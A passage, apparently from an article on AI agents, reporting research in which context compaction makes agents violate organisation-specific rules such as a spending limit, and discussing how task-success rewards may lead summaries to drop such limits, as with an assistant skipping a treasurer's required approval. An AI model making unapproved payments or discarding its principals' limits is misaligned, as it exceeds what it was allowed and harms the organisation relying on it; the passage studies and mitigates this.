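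Chen's results also show that ordinary safety training can protect some norms during compaction. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Norms learned in training are stored in the weights, so they remain when compaction removes the text. The treasurer's rule exists only in the context, and no developer could have trained it into the model in advance. Chen solved this by copying the rule back into the context after every summary, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations.

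Developers could also train models to write better summaries. *RECAP* (2026) notes that recent methods usually train the agent's actions and its summaries together and reward success at the task. Such a reward may give the model little reason to preserve a limit. If the treasurer's assistant forgets to ask for approval, it will finish paying the invoices sooner. To teach it to keep her rule, the reward would have to count an unapproved payment as a failure, even when the charity owed the money.
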